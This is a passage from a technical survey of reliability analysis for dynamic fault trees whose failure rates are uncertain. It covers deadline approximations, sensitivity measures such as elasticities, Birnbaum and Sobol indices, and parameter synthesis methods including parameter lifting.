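We can also make the answer a ratio of polynomials again by replacing the fixed deadline t with a random one that is exponentially distributed with mean t. The deadline is then one more event with a constant rate, η = 1/t. We add a transition at rate η from every working state to a new state, "time is up", and compute the probability of eventual failure in the enlarged chain. *Hybrid Risk Processes*, a 2025 paper on insurance, makes the same conversion to find the chance that an insurer is ruined within a fixed period, because solvency rules are concerned with such periods.

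In the monitor example, the monitor must be the first of three things to happen, and the component must then beat the clock:

μ/(α + μ + η) × α/(α + η)

For t = 1, μ = 1 and α = 2, this is 1/4 × 2/3, or 0.167. The exact answer is 0.231. One exponential clock approximates a deadline poorly because it often goes off much too early or much too late.

A clock with several stages rings at a less variable time. If the alarm rings only after k exponential waits in a row, each with mean t/k, the total wait still has mean t but varies less as k grows. The total wait has an Erlang distribution. Wherever the exact F(t) contains e^(−xt), the k-stage version contains 1/(1 + xt/k)^k, a ratio of polynomials that approaches e^(−xt) as k increases.

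| Deadline | Probability of failing before it |
|---|---|
| 1 exponential stage | 0.167 |
| 2 stages | 0.190 |
| 10 stages | 0.220 |
| 100 stages | 0.230 |
| Exactly t = 1 | 0.231 |

Convergence is slow, since doubling the number of stages only about halves the error once there are more than a few. Because the error shrinks so regularly, combining two results can cancel most of it. Twenty stages give 0.2254 and ten give 0.2202, so doubling the first figure and subtracting the second gives 0.2307. The same combination of the two formulas is still a ratio of polynomials. Adding stages makes the chain larger, because every working state needs a copy for each stage of the clock, so state elimination takes more work and produces formulas of higher degree.

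For rare failures, a random deadline gives too high a figure, although the figures in the table are too low. When F(t) is close to αμt²/2, the estimate depends on the average of the squared deadline, which is 2t² instead of t² for a single exponential clock, so the estimate is double the true value. With k stages, it is 1 + 1/k times the true value, or 10% too high for ten stages. If the system fails only after four component failures, F(t) grows like t⁴, and a single exponential clock gives 24 times the true value. Even ten stages overstate it by 72%. The method is therefore a poor match for highly redundant systems with short missions unless the analyst uses many stages or corrects for the known factor.

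Gómez-Corral, López-García and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting probabilities and hitting times in time-inhomogeneous level-dependent quasi-birth-death processes*, trace the technique's use in insurance, option pricing and a forestry problem, and link it to a classical formula for inverting Laplace transforms. They also use the stages to handle transition rates that change over time. Each stage stands for a slice of the period up to the deadline, and its rates are the averages of the true rates over that slice. Their examples are queues and epidemics. In a fault tree, the same method could represent parts that all age from the start of a mission, which a chain with constant rates cannot do.

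### Rates of very different size

The amount of computation uniformisation needs depends on the fastest rate in the chain, even if the fast events hardly affect the result. Suppose the monitor and the component each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and a technician repairs a broken monitor in six minutes on average, a rate of 10 per hour. The deadline is 100,000 hours. The clock must tick at least 10 times an hour, so the expected number of ticks is about a million. The actual number varies by only a thousand or so either way, so the series needs slightly more than a million terms. Nearly all of these ticks leave the system's state unchanged, because only about one component failure is likely in the whole period.

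Engineers call a model stiff when its rates differ this much, and Van Moorsel and Sanders, in *Adaptive uniformization*, name stiffness as one of the two main limits of the method. Their remedy changes the clock rate during the calculation, depending on which states the system can have reached after a given number of steps (*On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2013). This saves work as long as only slow failures are possible. Here a single failure of the monitor makes the fast repair possible, and the clock must then tick quickly for the rest of the period. *Numerical Methods for Reliability Evaluation of Markov Closed Fault-Tolerant Systems* tests another shortcut, detecting when the probabilities have settled. That won't help much here either, because the component's failure probability is still rising slowly at the deadline.

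Unknown rates make this worse. If we know only that the repair rate lies between 0.1 and 10 per hour, a single series for the whole range needs a clock fast enough for the upper end. We would have to compute a million terms even if the true rate were 0.1, for which about 10,000 would be enough. If the rates are left as symbols, a series of a million terms is infeasible.

Sums of exponentials don't have this problem, because the number of terms depends on the states and not on the speed of the transitions. Marie and colleagues give the example of an aircraft computer with three active units and two cold spares, which has to reconfigure itself after each failure before a second one occurs. Reconfiguration may be thousands of times as fast as failure, but ACE can solve the chain because each reconfiguration uses up a spare and the chain never returns to an earlier state. ACE doesn't apply to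 the repaired monitor, because its chain does return to earlier states.

A random deadline works well when the monitor can be repaired. After the first few minutes, the probability that the monitor is down at any given moment is close to μ/(μ + ρ), or about one in a million, where ρ is the repair rate. The component fails by the deadline with probability 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, so the unreliability is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁷. A ten-stage clock gives 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 3% too low, and needs only ten linked copies of a chain with two working states.

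## Which unknown rate matters most?

If a tree has twenty unknown rates, a test programme usually has the budget to estimate only a few of them precisely. We can calculate the result for any set of rates with a formula or a numerical method, but to choose which rates to test, we also need to know how strongly the result depends on each one.

### Derivatives and elasticities

The partial derivative of a result with respect to a rate measures how fast the result changes as that rate changes and the others stay fixed. For the motorbike at λ = 0.5, σ = 1 and d = 0.1, the derivative of the mean time to failure is −2.29 with respect to λ, the mounted wheels' rate, and −0.46 with respect to σ, the spare's rate. Adding 0.01 to λ therefore shortens the mean time by about 0.023, five times as much as adding 0.01 to σ.

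Equal steps are rarely a fair comparison. A step of 0.01 is 2% of λ but only 1% of σ, and in a real system one rate may be 10⁻³ per hour and another 10⁻⁸. The elasticity compares percentages instead. It is the percentage change in the result per one per cent change in the rate:

elasticity = (rate / result) × derivative

For the motorbike, the elasticities are −0.71 for λ and −0.29 for σ, so the mounted wheels matter about two and a half times as much as the spare, not five times.

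On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the elasticity is the slope of the curve. It therefore acts as an exponent: as long as an elasticity e stays roughly constant, multiplying the rate by k multiplies the result by k^e. This works much better for large changes than extending the straight line given by the derivative:

| Change | Mean time from the derivative | Mean time from the elasticity | Exact mean time |
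|---|---|---|---|
| Double λ | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Double σ | 1.15 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Multiply σ by ten | −2.53 | 0.83 | 1.05 |

The derivative gives a negative lifetime in the last row. The elasticity's estimate is also inaccurate there, because the elasticity does not stay at −0.29 as the rate changes, but it is about the right size. Elasticities therefore suit rates that an analyst knows only by order of magnitude.

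For short deadlines, the monitor example's unreliability is close to αμt²/2, so both elasticities are close to 1. Tenfold errors in both rates, in the same direction, then give a hundredfold error in the result. The elasticities change with longer deadlines. With α = 2 and μ = 1, they are 0.87 for α and 0.97 for μ at t = 0.1, but −0.03 and 0.77 at t = 1.

### A check from the units

Multiplying every rate by the same factor c has the same effect as running the whole system c times as fast. The mean time to failure is divided by c, the eventual failure probability stays the same, and the unreliability at t becomes what it used to be at ct. Differentiating each of these statements with respect to c, at c = 1, and dividing by the result gives the sum of the elasticities over all the rates:

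- −1 for the mean time to failure
- 0 for the eventual failure probability
- t·F′(t)/F(t) for the unreliability, where F′(t) is the probability density of the system failing at time t

The motorbike's elasticities, −0.71 and −0.29, do add up to −1. In the monitor example at t = 1, the elasticities add up to 0.74, which matches t·F′(t)/F(t) = 0.171/0.231. The sum includes repair rates but not dormancy factors, because dormancy factors have no units. If a program's elasticities break the rule, either the calculation is wrong or a rate is missing.

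The sums of the elasticities also give the effect of an error that all the rates share, for instance because they came from a handbook that overestimates them. If every rate is ten times too high, the mean time to failure is exactly ten times too short, however complicated the tree. The error in the unreliability can be much larger. For a system that fails only after four component failures, F(t) grows like t⁴ at first, so the elasticities add up to about 4 and the calculated unreliability is about 10,000 times too high.

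### The Birnbaum index

The best-known measure of a component's importance in fault tree analysis is the Birnbaum index. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk et al., 2022) defines it as the probability that the system has failed by time t given that the component has failed, minus the same probability given that the component has not. If the components fail independently, the index equals the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to the component's failure probability. It is also the probability that the other components are in a state where this one determines whether the system has failed. Storm computes the index for static trees.

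The index does not account for how likely the component itself is to fail. Suppose an AND gate has two inputs, which fail by the deadline with probabilities of 1% and 20%. The index is 0.20 for the first and 0.01 for the second, yet halving either probability halves the gate's failure probability. Multiplying the index by the component's failure probability and dividing by the system's corrects for this and gives 1 for both inputs. For rare failures, this measure is almost the same as the elasticity with respect to the component's failure rate.

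In a dynamic tree, the index can be positive even when raising the component's failure rate lowers the system's unreliability. In the monitor example with α = 8 and μ = t = 1, the component's index is positive, at 0.11, because the system can't have failed unless the component has. But raising α by 1% lowers the unreliability by 0.87%, because the component then more often breaks while the monitor still works. The index reflects only whether the component has failed by time t, while system failure in this tree also depends on the order of failures. The derivative with respect to the rate takes that order into account, so it is the safer guide for dynamic trees.

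The two measures work well together when the order-dependent gates sit in independent subtrees below a static top. The derivative of the system's unreliability with respect to a rate is then the Birnbaum index of the subtree multiplied by the derivative of the subtree's own unreliability, so there is no need to build a chain for the whole system. Yong Ou and Joanne Bechta Dugan published a modular sensitivity analysis for dynamic trees in 2000. *Reliability and Sensitivity Analysis of Embedded Systems with Modular Dynamic Fault Trees*, by Lo, Huang and colleagues (2005), also splits up the dynamic subtrees, which saves more time but loses some accuracy. *Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees* returns to the modular approach to avoid the rapid growth of the chains. *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance*, by Andrews and Lunt, extends the Birnbaum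 index and related measures to components that depend on each other in other ways.

### Getting derivatives without a formula

When a formula for the result exists, we can differentiate it. *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (Engelen, Pérez and Rao, 2025) shows that the solution function and all its partial derivatives can always be written as arithmetic circuits of size polynomial in the size of the chain. This relies on a classical result that a circuit computing a function and all its partial derivatives is only a constant factor larger than the circuit for the function alone.

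To rank the rates around one best guess, we don't need the formula at all. Take the monitor with repair, with μ = 1, α = 2 and ρ = 10. Let p be the probability of eventual failure from "both working" and q the probability from "monitor down". Then

(α + μ)p = μq

(α + ρ)q = α + ρp

which gives p = 1/13 and q = 3/13. Differentiating both equations with respect to μ gives

(α + μ)p′ = μq′ + (q − p)

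(α + ρ)q′ = ρp′

These are linear equations for the derivatives p′ and q′, with the same coefficients as before but different constants. They give p′ = 12/169. The same calculation gives −1/169 for both α and ρ. The elasticities are 12/13, −2/13 and −10/13, which add up to zero as they should.

Engineers have computed such sensitivities since at least the 1980s. Blake (1987) used them to look for bottlenecks in multiprocessor computers in his doctoral thesis at Duke University, *Comparative Analysis of Multistage Interconnection Networks*. The thesis includes scaled sensitivities for both the mean time to failure and the unreliability. He published on the method with Andrew Reibman and Kishor Trivedi in 1988.

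Solving one extra system of equations per parameter becomes slow when there are thousands of parameters. Badings, Junges and colleagues timed it in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (2023), using discrete-time chains with expected rewards. For a chain with 80,000 states and 9,831 parameters, computing the expected reward took 26 seconds, and computing all the derivatives would have taken an estimated 94 minutes. Their alternative finds the k largest derivatives without computing the rest. It gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k, and uses a linear programming solver to maximise the weighted sum of the derivatives. The best solution puts all the weight on the k largest. This method found the largest derivative in just under six minutes and the ten largest in 22 minutes.

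The closed form in the same paper permits a shortcut that these timings leave out. One further system of equations, with the original matrix transposed, gives the expected total time that the chain spends in each state. The derivative with respect to the rate of a single transition is then

(expected time in the state it leaves) × (result in the state it enters − result in the state it leaves)

In the repair example, the system spends an average of 6/13 of a time unit in "both working", and a monitor failure raises the probability of eventual failure from 1/13 to 3/13. Multiplying that time by the increase in probability gives 6/13 × 2/13 = 12/169, as before. All the derivatives come from two linear systems and some multiplication, however many parameters there are, so the linear programme looks unnecessary for ordinary chains.

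If a rate appears on several transitions, we add their contributions. The component's rate α appears on two transitions. The one from "both working" leads to safety and contributes −6/169, and the one from "monitor down" leads to failure and contributes 5/169. The total, −1/169, is small because the two contributions nearly cancel, but they may not cancel at other rates.

When there is a deadline, the value of being in a state depends on how much time is left, so a program has to compute the derivatives over time along with the probabilities. If the chain is too large for this, the program can estimate the derivatives by simulation. *Likelihood ratio sensitivity analysis for Markovian models of highly dependable systems* reports that such estimates were not significantly noisier than simulated estimates of the results themselves.

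### Where the slope at one point misleads

In the monitor example with μ = t = 1, the unreliability is about 0.035 at α = 0.1, peaks at about 0.231 near α = 1.9, and falls to about 0.091 at α = 10. It is lower at the extremes because a very reliable component seldom breaks before the deadline, and a very unreliable one usually breaks while the monitor is still working. At α = 2, the elasticity with respect to α is only −0.03 because the curve is almost flat near its peak. An analyst who ranked the rates at this point would wrongly conclude that α hardly matters and spend the whole testing budget on the monitor.

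Calculating the unreliability only at the ends of a rate's range can miss the worst case. For α between 0.1 and 10, the larger of the two end values is 0.091, but the unreliability peaks inside the range at two and a half times that value. With several uncertain rates, checking every combination of highest and lowest values can miss the worst case in the same way.

Parameters can also have effects in unexpected directions in larger models. Haverkort and Meeuwissen (1995), in *Sensitivity & Uncertainty Analysis of Markov-Reward Models*, studied SIFT, a fault-tolerant flight control computer with several processors and data buses. Increasing the share of bus failures that the computer handles without crashing made it more dependable, as expected, but lowered its expected performance. This happened because more bus failures led to separate repairs instead of a crash and restart of the whole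 system, and in this model the restart was better for performance.

### Proving that a rate works in one direction

A result is monotonic in a rate if raising that rate never lowers the result, or never raises it. The worst case for that rate is then at a known end of its range. The unreliability of a static tree is always monotonic in every failure rate, so the priority gates are the first place to check for non-monotonic behavior in a dynamic tree.

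Three calculations can disprove monotonicity. In the monitor example with μ = t = 1, the values α = 0.1, 1 and 10 give 0.035, 0.200 and 0.091, which rise and then fall. No number of calculations can prove monotonicity, because the curve might turn between points. With a formula, we could use a solver to check whether its derivative changes sign, but this is slow for all but small models.

In *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?*, Spel, Junges and Katoen (2019) present a test that takes less computation to find whether the eventual failure probability rises or falls with a parameter. Their program first tries to rank the states by how likely they are to lead to failure, using mainly the structure of the chain. In the monitor example without repair, the order from best to worst is "safe", "both working", "monitor down" and "failed". The program then checks in each state whether raising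 a parameter shifts probability towards better or worse states. Raising μ affects only "both working", where it makes the worse outcome more likely, so the failure probability increases with μ. Raising α makes the better outcome more likely in "both working" and changes nothing in "monitor down", which leads to failure anyway, so the failure probability decreases with α.

If the effect's direction differs between states, the test is inconclusive. With repair, raising α still helps in "both working" but does harm in "monitor down", where the component might break before the technician arrives. Yet the formula μ/(α + μ + ρ) shows that the probability always falls as α rises. Eliminating the loop between the two states first, as Spel and colleagues do in some models, would settle this case. In general, the program outputs "increasing", "decreasing" or "unknown", and a result marked "unknown"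 may still be monotonic.

In their experiments, the program recognised monotonicity in all six sets of test models that had it, and 100 sample points were enough to rule it out in the other four sets. The largest model had more than ten million states and took about a second to check. In a set of gambling models, the check took between 1 and 21 seconds, while Storm could not compute the formula within four hours. None of these models was a fault tree. Spel and colleagues also prove that deciding monotonicity is at least as hard as checking whether a whole region of parameter values meets a limit, so no test can be this fast on every chain. Engelen and colleagues sped up the check in many cases by first merging some of the states that always have equal chances of reaching the target.

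The test covers neither the mean time to failure nor fixed deadlines. A random deadline with rate η would bring deadlines within its reach, because it turns the unreliability into an eventual failure probability. For the monitor example, that probability is

μ/(α + μ + η) × α/(α + η)

Here too, raising α helps in one state and does harm in the other, so the test would be inconclusive. This time that result is correct, because the expression rises with α up to a peak and then falls. The peak is at α = √(η(μ + η)), which is about 1.4 for μ = η = 1. The exact peak is at 1.9, so the approximation correctly predicts a peak but places it at too small an α.

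### How much each rate contributes to the uncertainty

A rate with a large elasticity may not be worth testing if we already know it well. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery vehicle that slips with an unknown probability on each of five types of terrain. The expected journey time was most sensitive to the slip probability on the fourth type, with a derivative of 23 steps, compared with 16 for the first. But there were already 60 observations of the fourth type and only 12 of the first. One more observation of the first would lower the upper bound on the journey time by about 2.7 steps, and one more of the fourth by less than 0.1. In two larger experiments, choosing observations by how much they would lower the bound brought it close to the true value sooner than three other strategies, including always observing the parameter with the widest interval.

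For rates known by order of magnitude, we can combine sensitivity and uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. If the errors in the rates are independent, then approximately

variance of log(result) = sum of (elasticity)² × variance of log(rate)

Suppose that both elasticities are 1, as in the monitor example with a short deadline, and that the possible values of μ span a factor of ten and those of α a factor of a hundred. If the logarithm of each rate is uniformly distributed over its range, the range for log α is twice as wide as that for log μ, so its variance is four times as large. Then α accounts for 80% of the uncertainty and μ for 20%.

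Haverkort and Meeuwissen tested the corresponding approximation on an ordinary scale, using a unit with a standby whose failure rates ranged over a factor of a thousand. The approximation gave an average performance of 0.9856, while simulation gave 0.9848 if the two rates were independent and 0.9839 if they rose and fell together. The approximation therefore underestimated the shortfall from perfect performance by about 5% in the first case and 11% in the second. Adding second-order terms removed nearly all of the first error and about 70% of the second.

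Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid the approximation by using the whole range of each rate. The first-order index of a rate is the share of the result's variance that comes from that rate on its own. To find it, we fix the rate at a value, average the result over all the other rates, and see how much this average varies as the fixed value changes. The monitor example at t = 1 is small enough to do by hand if each rate is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, three values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

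| Unreliability at t = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| α = 1 | 0.026 | 0.200 | 0.541 |
| α = 10 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.500 |

The column averages are 0.013, 0.108 and 0.375, and their variance is 60% of the variance of all nine numbers, so the first-order index of μ is 60%. The row averages are 0.041, 0.256 and 0.200, which give α a first-order index of 21%, even though its effect rises and then falls. The remaining 19% comes from the interaction between the two rates, because changing α makes a much bigger difference when the monitor is poor. The total index of a rate includes its interactions, so it is 79% for μ and 40% for α. A rate can safely be fixed at any plausible value if its total index is close to zero, but a small first-order index does not guarantee this.

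The shares depend on how we measure the result. For the logarithm of the unreliability, they are 76% for μ, 22% for α and less than 2% for the interaction. The approximate formula gives similar shares, 76% and 24%, when we take the elasticities at the centre of the table, but it gives α less than 1% when we take them at α = 2.

Real analyses replace the nine cells with thousands of random sets of rates. The usual scheme for k rates and N samples needs N(k + 2) evaluations, or 22,000 for twenty rates and a thousand samples. This is quick with a formula but slow when each evaluation requires solving a large chain. The indices also depend on the probability distribution chosen for each rate, and the standard version assumes that the rates are independent. Because the indices divide up the variance, they don't show the worst case, so the 60% and 21% above don't indicate that the unreliability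 can reach 0.54.

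## Which rates keep the risk below a limit?

Elasticities and Sobol indices show which rates matter, but a safety requirement is usually a limit, such as a mean time to failure of at least 1.5 or a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁸. When the rates could lie anywhere in a range, parameter synthesis searches that range for the values at which the system meets the limit.

### One point, a whole region or a map

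Suppose the monitor example must have an eventual failure probability of at most 10%, with μ between 1 and 2 and α between 10 and 30. We might want to know several things about this region.

The feasibility problem is to decide whether at least one point in the region meets the limit. Here the point μ = 1, α = 20 meets it, with a probability of 4.8%. Finding such a point helps a designer who can still choose the components. It is little use to someone whose component is already fixed and has an unknown rate, because the true rate may be somewhere else in the region.

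Verification means checking whether every point in the region meets the limit. This region fails because the risk is 17% at μ = 2 and α = 10. This check is usually the one that matters when rates are unknown rather than adjustable.

A failed verification doesn't show how much of the region is unsafe, so the analyst may want a map of it. We can draw an exact map for this example, because the probability is at most 10% wherever α is at least 9μ. With larger formulas, the border between the safe and unsafe parts is a complicated curve. Junges and colleagues therefore define an approximate version of the task. A program covers the region with boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe and stops once they make up a chosen percentage of it. The remaining boxes, mostly small ones along the border, stay undecided.

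### Searching for a counterexample

With a formula for the result, we can hand verification to a constraint solver such as Z3. To prove a region safe, we ask the solver for a point in it that breaks the limit:

μ/(α + μ) > 0.1, with 1 ≤ μ ≤ 2 and 10 ≤ α ≤ 30

The solver can return μ = 2 and α = 10. If α ranges from 20 to 30 instead, no point exceeds the limit, because the first inequality amounts to 9μ > α, and 9μ is at most 18. This proves that all of the infinitely many points in the region are safe. To prove a region unsafe, we reverse the inequality and check that no point meets the limit.

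PROPhESY, the program that Junges and colleagues describe, uses such checks to draw the map. It calculates the result at a few sample points, then picks a box whose samples are all safe or all unsafe and has a solver check whether the same holds for the whole box. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds that point to the samples and tries smaller boxes. It can choose boxes by cutting them in half or by growing the largest rectangle that contains only safe or only unsafe samples. Large rectangles cover the region quickly when the check succeeds, but it fails more often for them.

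The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of unknown rates. Suppose we halve every side of each undecided box in each round. If the border is smooth, the undecided share of the region roughly halves each time, so it takes about seven rounds to get below 1%. By then, around 128 boxes lie along the border with two unknown rates, around 16,000 with three, and around 10¹⁹ with ten. Mapping a region this way is realistic only for a handful of rates at a time.

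### Parameter lifting

The solver needs either a formula or one extra unknown for every state, and either way the problem becomes too large as the chain grows. In 2016 Tim Quatmann and colleagues introduced parameter lifting, which needs neither. It uses standard numerical methods to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the risk for a whole region of failure rates.

In the example of the monitor with repair, suppose the monitor fails at rate μ = 1, the technician repairs it at rate ρ = 10, and the component's rate α is only known to lie between 1 and 4. The probability that the system eventually fails must be at most 12%. The formula μ/(α + μ + ρ) gives a probability between 6.7% and 8.3%, so the whole range of α is safe. With parameter lifting, we have to establish this without the formula.

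1. **Drop the requirement that α is the same everywhere.** In "both working", α affects whether the component breaks before the monitor. In "monitor down", it affects whether the component breaks before the repair. We now allow α to take a different value in each state.
2. **Keep only the ends of the range.** With everything else fixed, the result is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in the value of α in one state. Such a fraction either rises throughout the range or falls throughout it, so the extremes occur at α = 1 or α = 4.
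3. **Find the worst combination.** Each state now has two versions, one for each end of the range. A chain with such alternatives is a Markov decision process, and standard algorithms find the combination with the highest failure probability. Here it is α = 1 in "both working", where a breakdown of the component is harmless, and α = 4 in "monitor down", where it is fatal. With p and q as the failure probabilities from these two states, p = q/2 and q = 2/7 + 5p/7, which gives p = 2/9, or 22%.
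4. **Compare the bounds with the limit.** If the upper bound is within the limit, the region is safe. If the lower bound is above the limit, the region is unsafe. Here the opposite choices give a lower bound of 2.2%, so the check is inconclusive.
5. **Split the region and try again.**

| Range of α | Upper bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 12.5% | 7.7% |
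| 1 to 1.5 | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 to 3 | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 to 4 | 8.7% | 7.1% |

The last four rows are all below 12% and together cover the whole range, so seven checks prove it safe.

The bound of 22% applies to a component that is reliable while the monitor works and four times as likely to fail once the monitor is down. If α is a single constant, the component can't behave this way, and the bound is too pessimistic. Splitting the interval for α tightens the bound because both values of α must then come from the same short interval and can't differ by much. As the intervals shrink, the bound approaches the true value. But if the component might fail faster once the monitor is down, for example because the same shock damages both, then 22% is a fair bound and the formula is too optimistic.

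Wider ranges make the loss worse. If α lies between 0.1 and 10, the first bound is 83%, but the true maximum is 9%. Even with the best cutting points, proving the 12% limit takes ten pieces, compared with three for the range from 1 to 4.

The bound is too loose only when a higher rate raises the risk in one state and lowers it in another. In a static tree without repair, another component failure never helps, so the upper end of every rate's range is the worst choice in every state, and the first bound is exact. Splitting is needed mainly because of priority gates, and also for regions that contain both safe and unsafe points. If a monotonicity check shows that increasing a rate always raises the risk or always lowers it, the program can also avoid splitting that rate's range.

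According to Junges and colleagues, the method requires a closed box as the region, with no transitions appearing or vanishing inside it, and probabilities leaving each state that are simple enough that the extremes occur at the ends of the parameter ranges. Chains from fault trees meet the last condition if no rate contains a squared parameter. The method also works for the mean time to failure. But a state with k unknown rates has 2ᵏ versions, so a state with twenty working components, each with its own unknown rate, has about a million.

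### How hard the problem is in general

Feasibility is as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. According to *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen, Pérez and Winkler, 2020), this problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm is fast in every case.

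A region is safe exactly when no point in it breaks the limit, so verifying a region is as hard, in this sense, as finding a point that breaks the limit. The difficulty comes from the number of parameters. According to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the time needed is polynomial in the size of the chain if the number of parameters is fixed.

The chain of a fault tree without repair never returns to an earlier state, but this alone does not make the problem easier. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems of this difficulty, includes feasibility for parametric chains without loops. That result is about discrete-time chains in general, and fault trees may have extra structure that helps.

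In practice, finding one set of rates that keeps the risk below the limit is much easier than proving that every set in a region does, because one successful guess is enough. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalized Parameter Lifting* that search methods for the first problem, feasibility, can handle thousands of parameters. For the second, verification, they consider parameter lifting the only viable approach for all but toy examples.

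### The first synthesis for dynamic fault trees

Volk and colleagues published what they believed was the first method for finding acceptable failure rates in dynamic fault trees. They built the parametric chain, used state elimination to get the formula, and used PROPhESY with a constraint solver to divide the parameter space. The method did not yet include parameter lifting.

In one example, a motorbike's first wheel fails at an unknown rate x, its second at rate 1 and its spare at an unknown rate y. The output is a plot of x against y. Green boxes mark rates that guarantee a mean time to failure above 1.5, red boxes mark rates that guarantee it is below 1.5, and white areas are undecided. For a given first wheel, someone buying a spare could use the plot to see how high its failure rate can be while keeping the mean time to failure above 1.5.

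The method worked for the moderately sized trees in the literature, with up to 20 basic events and up to three unknown rates. The formula for the textbook computer system has over 400 terms in its numerator. Computing it took five seconds, but deciding 90% of the parameter space took up to four minutes.

The unknown rates were the main obstacle. When all the rates were known, the same program computed the mean time to failure for 157 of 164 test trees, with a limit of one hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per tree. The older program DFTCalc computed it for 140.

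Junges and colleagues later returned to the textbook computer system, leaving two failure rates unknown, those of the software interface and the spare processor. The chain for the larger of their two versions had 145 states, or 49 after merging equivalent ones. The resulting formula was a fraction with 408 terms in the numerator and 425 in the denominator. Computing it took three seconds with the best of their elimination methods and nine with a typical one.

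Volk and colleagues also give a small tree, with known rates of 1 and 100 and one unknown rate x, whose mean time to failure is not monotonic in x. We can build a tree with the same rates that behaves this way. Take the monitor example with a monitor that fails at rate 100 and a component that fails at rate x, and add a separate fault that brings the system down at rate 1 whatever else has happened. Then

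mean time to failure = [1 + 100/(x + 1) + x] / (x + 101)

At x = 0 the component never fails, so only the separate fault matters and the mean is 1. As x rises, the mean falls to about 0.18 near x = 10, because the monitor nearly always fails first and the component fails soon after. Beyond that, the mean rises back towards 1, because a component that fails very quickly usually does so while the monitor can still catch it.

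Suppose the mean must be at least 0.25. Then x can be at most 3.6 or above 27.7, so this component has no single highest tolerable failure rate. An engineer who found x = 2 and x = 40 acceptable would be wrong to conclude that x = 10 is too. A synthesis method has to find both acceptable ranges and the gap between them.

### Generalised parameter lifting

Parameter lifting loses precision when the same unknown appears in several states. Heck and colleagues reduce the loss by rewriting the chain before computing any bounds. In their main example, the system reaches the target by taking three steps in a row, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum probability of reaching the target is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 17.5%. Ordinary lifting allows p = 0.6 in the first step and p = 0.3 in the second, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%.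 Splitting the region to prove that the probability stays within a 20% limit takes at least six checks.

Their big-step transformation merges the two steps that involve p into one with probability p(1 − p). The program then computes the range of this expression directly, which shows that it never exceeds 0.25. The bound is now exactly 17.5%, and one check is enough. Full state elimination would also recover all the lost precision, but it could produce an enormous formula. The big-step transformation is a partial elimination that merges steps sharing a single parameter.

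An expression such as p(1 − p) can have its maximum inside the range of p, so checking only the ends is no longer enough. Generalised parameter lifting therefore replaces each transition probability with an interval containing all its possible values, and uses algorithms for interval Markov chains, which treat each interval as a separate unknown. Verifying an interval chain takes polynomial time and doesn't require listing every combination of extreme values. In a test with many parameters on the transitions out of a single state, ordinary lifting took 126 seconds for a model of size 23 and ran out of its 32 gigabytes of memory at size 24. The generalised version took less than a second at every size up to 32.

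Intervals may include zero, so a transition can be absent in part of the region, and the program can handle yes-or-no parameters alongside continuous ones. Heck and colleagues checked a power management system with sixteen yes-or-no design choices and two uncertain probabilities. Their program proved a bound for all 65,536 designs at once in 0.62 seconds, while checking them individually took 699 seconds. An engineer could use the same approach to check whether a limit holds with or without optional spares.

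The big-step transformation brought the largest gains. With it, the program finished one network protocol with 100 parameters in two seconds and did not split the region, whereas without it the program exceeded the one-hour limit at five parameters. On some other models the gain was small, or the transformation took more time than it saved. On problems that both could solve, the interval method on its own took on average about 1.5 times as long as ordinary lifting.

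These were discrete-time models of protocols, circuits and planning problems, not fault trees. The transformation by Heck and colleagues would need some adaptation, because they define transition probabilities as polynomials and a fault tree produces fractions such as μ/(α + μ). Fault trees could clearly still benefit from it, since each rate appears in every state where its component still works.

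### Limits with a deadline

The methods so far do not cover limits on the unreliability F(t). For these, Volk and colleagues suggested building on a method that Češka and colleagues developed for biochemical reactions. The program PRISM-PSY now implements that method, using a variant of uniformisation to compute bounds for a whole region.

At each uniformisation step, the program computes the highest and lowest possible probability of each state, given the ranges of the rates. These bounds hold for every combination of rates within those ranges. *On Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems by Probabilistic Model Checking* reports that the computing time grows in the same way as for ordinary uniformisation.

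The dependence between states is lost here too, and the rates may even change from one tick to the next. In the monitor example without repair, with μ = t = 1 and α between 1 and 4, the true unreliability lies between 18.7% and 23.1%, while the bounds are 10.8% and 37.4%. Splitting the range of α at 2 lowers the upper bounds for the two parts to 29.7% and 28.5%, and further splits bring the bounds closer to the true values.

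PRISM-PSY requires each transition rate to be a known constant times a single parameter, so it can't handle an unknown dormancy factor multiplied by an unknown failure rate. It also requires an ordinary Markov chain, so it can't analyse the Markov automata that arise when a fault tree leaves the order of triggered failures open.

Van de Glind and colleagues extended region methods to these automata in June 2026. They cut the period up to the deadline into short steps of length δ and assume that at most one timed transition happens in each. They then apply parameter lifting to the resulting discrete-time model. Three errors separate the computed bounds from the true probability:

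- **Discretisation.** Two failures can occur within one step. If r is the highest exit rate in the region, this error is at most 1 − e^(−rt)(1 + rδ)^(t/δ), or roughly r²tδ/2 for short steps.
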